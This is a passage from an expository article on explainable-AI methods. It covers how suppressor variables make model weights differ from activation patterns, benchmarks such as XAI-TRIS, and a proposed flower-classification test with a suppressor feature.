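Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general result for two features. If the noise in them has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). Their cosine similarity with (1, 0) is

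1 / √(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

which can be arbitrarily close to 0. Wilming and colleagues also worked out what popular explanation methods return for this classifier. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a weight whenever the noise is correlated. The nearest point on the boundary involves the suppressor too. From the point (1, 2), which is in class −1, the shortest route to x₁ − x₂ = 0 ends at (1.5, 1.5), so it changes both features equally.

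### Converting weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues recommend keeping the classifier but reporting how strongly each feature varies with its output. For a linear model with output w·x, the covariance of feature j with the output is

a_j = Cov(x_j, w·x) = Σ_k Cov(x_j, x_k) w_k

In matrix form this is a = Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the features. They call a the activation pattern. In the first example, x₁ has a variance of 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) therefore give

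a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The weights specify how to combine the measurements to extract the signal, while the pattern describes how the signal appears in each measurement. If the features are uncorrelated and standardised, their covariance matrix C is the identity matrix and the two vectors are the same.

This formula also clarifies why Vlassopoulos and colleagues require decorrelated features for their boundary method. Measuring distance in decorrelated features shortens changes that follow the data's usual correlations. The shortest route to a hyperplane, translated back into the original features, then runs along Cw, the activation pattern. From (1, 2), it leads to (2, 2), changing only x₁. The "direction of minimal change" is therefore (1, −1) if distance ignores the correlation and (1, 0) if it accounts for it. The hyperplane's coefficients in the original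 features are (1, −1) either way, so a tester with correlated features has to specify which vector a method should return.

### A benchmark with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on 8 × 8 pixel images, each the sum of a signal, a distractor and noise. The signal is a pair of blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, and its sign depends on the class. The distractor is a pair of blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength varies at random. Correlated noise covers the whole image. A classifier can use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left, although the upper right pixels are independent of the class.

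The researchers used five signal strengths, with weights from 0 to 0.08 in the sum, and generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images for each strength. They trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each set, and these models were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength. The ground truth for the explanations was the set of pixels that contain the signal, so it was based on statistical association rather than the models' weights.

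They scored the absolute weights with two metrics, AUROC and PREC90. AUROC, the AUC that Laugel and colleagues used, here measures how well the weights separate signal pixels from the rest. PREC90 sets a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the pixels without signal, then measures what share of the pixels above it contain signal. A model may not need all the signal pixels, so PREC90 hardly penalises an explanation for omitting some.

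Without any signal, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, as expected. With a signal, the median levelled off at around 0.6 for LIME and for two permutation methods, which shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the model gets. The permutation methods even gave less importance to the lower left blob, which contains only signal, than to the upper right blob, which contains none. SHAP did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods (FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution) came close to a perfect score at the highest signal strength.

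The winners' success is unsurprising because the activation pattern estimates the covariances that define the truth in this test. LIME's low score is harder to interpret. LIME estimates the weights of a linear model, so the test penalises it for giving weight to suppressors even when those weights are correct. But the plain gradient, which returns the weights themselves, came third in a separate image-by-image comparison of methods for neural networks, so some of LIME's shortfall may be estimation error.

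Wilming and colleagues don't claim that their numbers hold for other data. They say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, and recommend simulations designed for each application.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four classification problems:

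- **Linear:** one class has a T in the upper left and the other has an L in the lower right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of being added to it.
- **Rigid:** the shapes are shifted and rotated at random.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, added to the background with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

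The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape can reveal the noise inside it and act as a suppressor. Models seem to use this information, since the linear model classified 100% of test images correctly on smoothed backgrounds with a signal weight of 0.02, but only 89.7% on white noise with a higher weight of 0.03.

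Clark and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to a linear model and two kinds of neural network. They scored explanations partly by the share of total importance that fell on the shapes. Scores were usually worse with smoothed backgrounds than with white noise. No method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but lost much of their advantage on most of the other problems, especially when the shapes moved around.

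On the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image without using the model. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes in the rigid problem stand out unusually clearly, which probably helps an edge detector.

The XOR problem also exposes a weakness in the definition of importance. Each pixel of the T gets a positive signal in half the images of each class and a negative one in the other half, so the pixel by itself is independent of the class. If importance requires a single feature to be associated with the class, no pixel in these images is important, although the shapes completely determine the class. Clark and colleagues sensibly count the shapes' pixels as important anyway, but they are wrong to call this equivalent to the earlier definition. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged that the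 information may lie in dependencies between features and that such cases need a better definition.

Later work has tried to extend the activation pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) tested PatternLocal, a local version for non-linear models, on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) reports that PatternLocal and a version for additive models improved performance on non-linear benchmarks.

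Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that data alone can't show how important a feature is in combination with others. In the two-measurement example, x₂ is independent of the class but becomes informative once x₁ is known, so a method that considers the features together can assign x₂ an association with the class that it doesn't have by itself. Their version of Shapley values corrects for this but requires knowing which variables cause which.

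In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images with no watermarks, with watermarks that depended on the class, or with watermarks unrelated to the class. They found that a structure's visual prominence affected its importance score more than any association the network had learned did. This is a problem whether importance is defined by a feature's association with the class or by its coefficient in the model, because visual prominence is neither.

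### Does the model use the suppressor?

One could reply that the classifier uses x₂, so an explanation of the classifier should include it. Replacing x₂ with its average value lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%. A hospital that stopped measuring x₂ because its entry in the activation pattern was zero would make the model much less accurate. If we take the trained model as the truth, (1, −1) is correct.

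Wilming and colleagues accept that a list of influential features may help a developer debug a model. They object that correlated features can't vary independently, so changing one at a time may reveal little about the model in normal use. In the example, a real increase in the noise raises x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output unchanged. The weight of −1 on x₂ describes how the output changes when someone edits x₂ in the record and leaves x₁ alone.

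A model that subtracts a suppressor seems to use it, even though the model's output can be statistically independent of the suppressor. The output x₁ − x₂ is independent of the noise only because the model subtracts x₂, and it would vary with the noise if the model ignored x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues instead treat this independence as a reason to question whether the model "uses" the suppressor at all.

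Their stronger point is that a weight doesn't show why the model needs a feature. In their example, a hiring model has a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The attribute may carry information about job performance, or the model may be using it to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. Suppose a test underestimates women's ability by a fixed amount and the model corrects for this. A man and a woman with the same test score then get different predictions, but those of equal ability get the same one. A regulator would want to know both facts, but the weights show only that predictions differ at equal scores.

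Different questions about the two-measurement example therefore have different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the output respond if someone edits one measurement? | By +1 per unit of x₁ and −1 per unit of x₂ |
| Which measurements does the model need for perfect accuracy? | Both |
| Which measurement is associated with the class? | Only x₁ |
| Which measurement could someone alter to change the true class? | Neither |

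The last answer is that neither standard shows whether changing a feature would change the real outcome. The class affects x₁, but x₁ does not affect the class, so changing x₁ would not change the class, just as treating a symptom need not cure the disease. A hyperplane's coefficients may show a refused mortgage applicant how to change the bank's decision, but neither they nor an association vector can show whether the same steps would make her less likely to default. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer at once, and that researchers should define the question before they design a method to answer it.

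### Petals and the class of a flower

The flower data contain no suppressors of this kind, because the program draws the five parameters independently and none contains noise that another could cancel. After standardisation, the covariance formula returns each hyperplane's coefficients unchanged. But a feature's association with the class across all flowers can differ greatly from its coefficient in either hyperplane.

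Petal length shows this best because it has opposite effects in the two conditions. Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't report the features' correlations with the class, but the class rule and the ranges determine them. The table compares these correlations with the two normal vectors, scaled to length one.

| Parameter | Correlation with class A | Colour hyperplane | Sepal hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|
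| Petal length | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.49 |
| Petal width | 0.03 | −0.60 | 0.73 |
| Sepal length | 0.27 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Sepal width | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | −0.48 | −0.70 | 0 |

Petal length and petal width have almost zero correlation with the class, but both are still related to it. The share of flowers in class A is 39% at the shortest petal length, 52% at the average and 43% at the longest. For petal width, the shares are 25% at the narrowest, 61% at the average and 31% at the widest. Correlation doesn't capture most of this relationship because the share rises and then falls, but a test for non-linear association would detect it with enough flowers.

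By both standards, therefore, four of the parameters matter and sepal width doesn't, but the sizes of the weights differ. The vector of correlations has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the colour hyperplane and 0.30 with the sepal hyperplane, so a method that reported the overall linear association perfectly would score poorly in the flower test. This is roughly what happened to the GLOBAL baseline (best-match similarity 0.454), because when the features are independent, the weights of a linear model fitted to all the data are roughly proportional to the features' correlations with the class.

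The disagreement largely disappears if the tester measures association locally. Among flowers drawn from a small region around a point on the colour hyperplane, those with longer petals are clearly more likely to be in class B. If the parameters vary independently and by similar standardised amounts in that region, their covariances with the class are roughly proportional to the hyperplane's coefficients.

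Separating the two standards would require a flower test with a suppressor. A tester could record petal length with a random measurement error and supply the error as a sixth feature. The true petal length is the recorded length minus the error, so each condition of the class rule would have coefficients of 0.33 on the recorded length and −0.33 on the error. The error would be independent of the class, so a method that reports association should give it no weight, but a method that recovers hyperplanes should give it a substantial weight.
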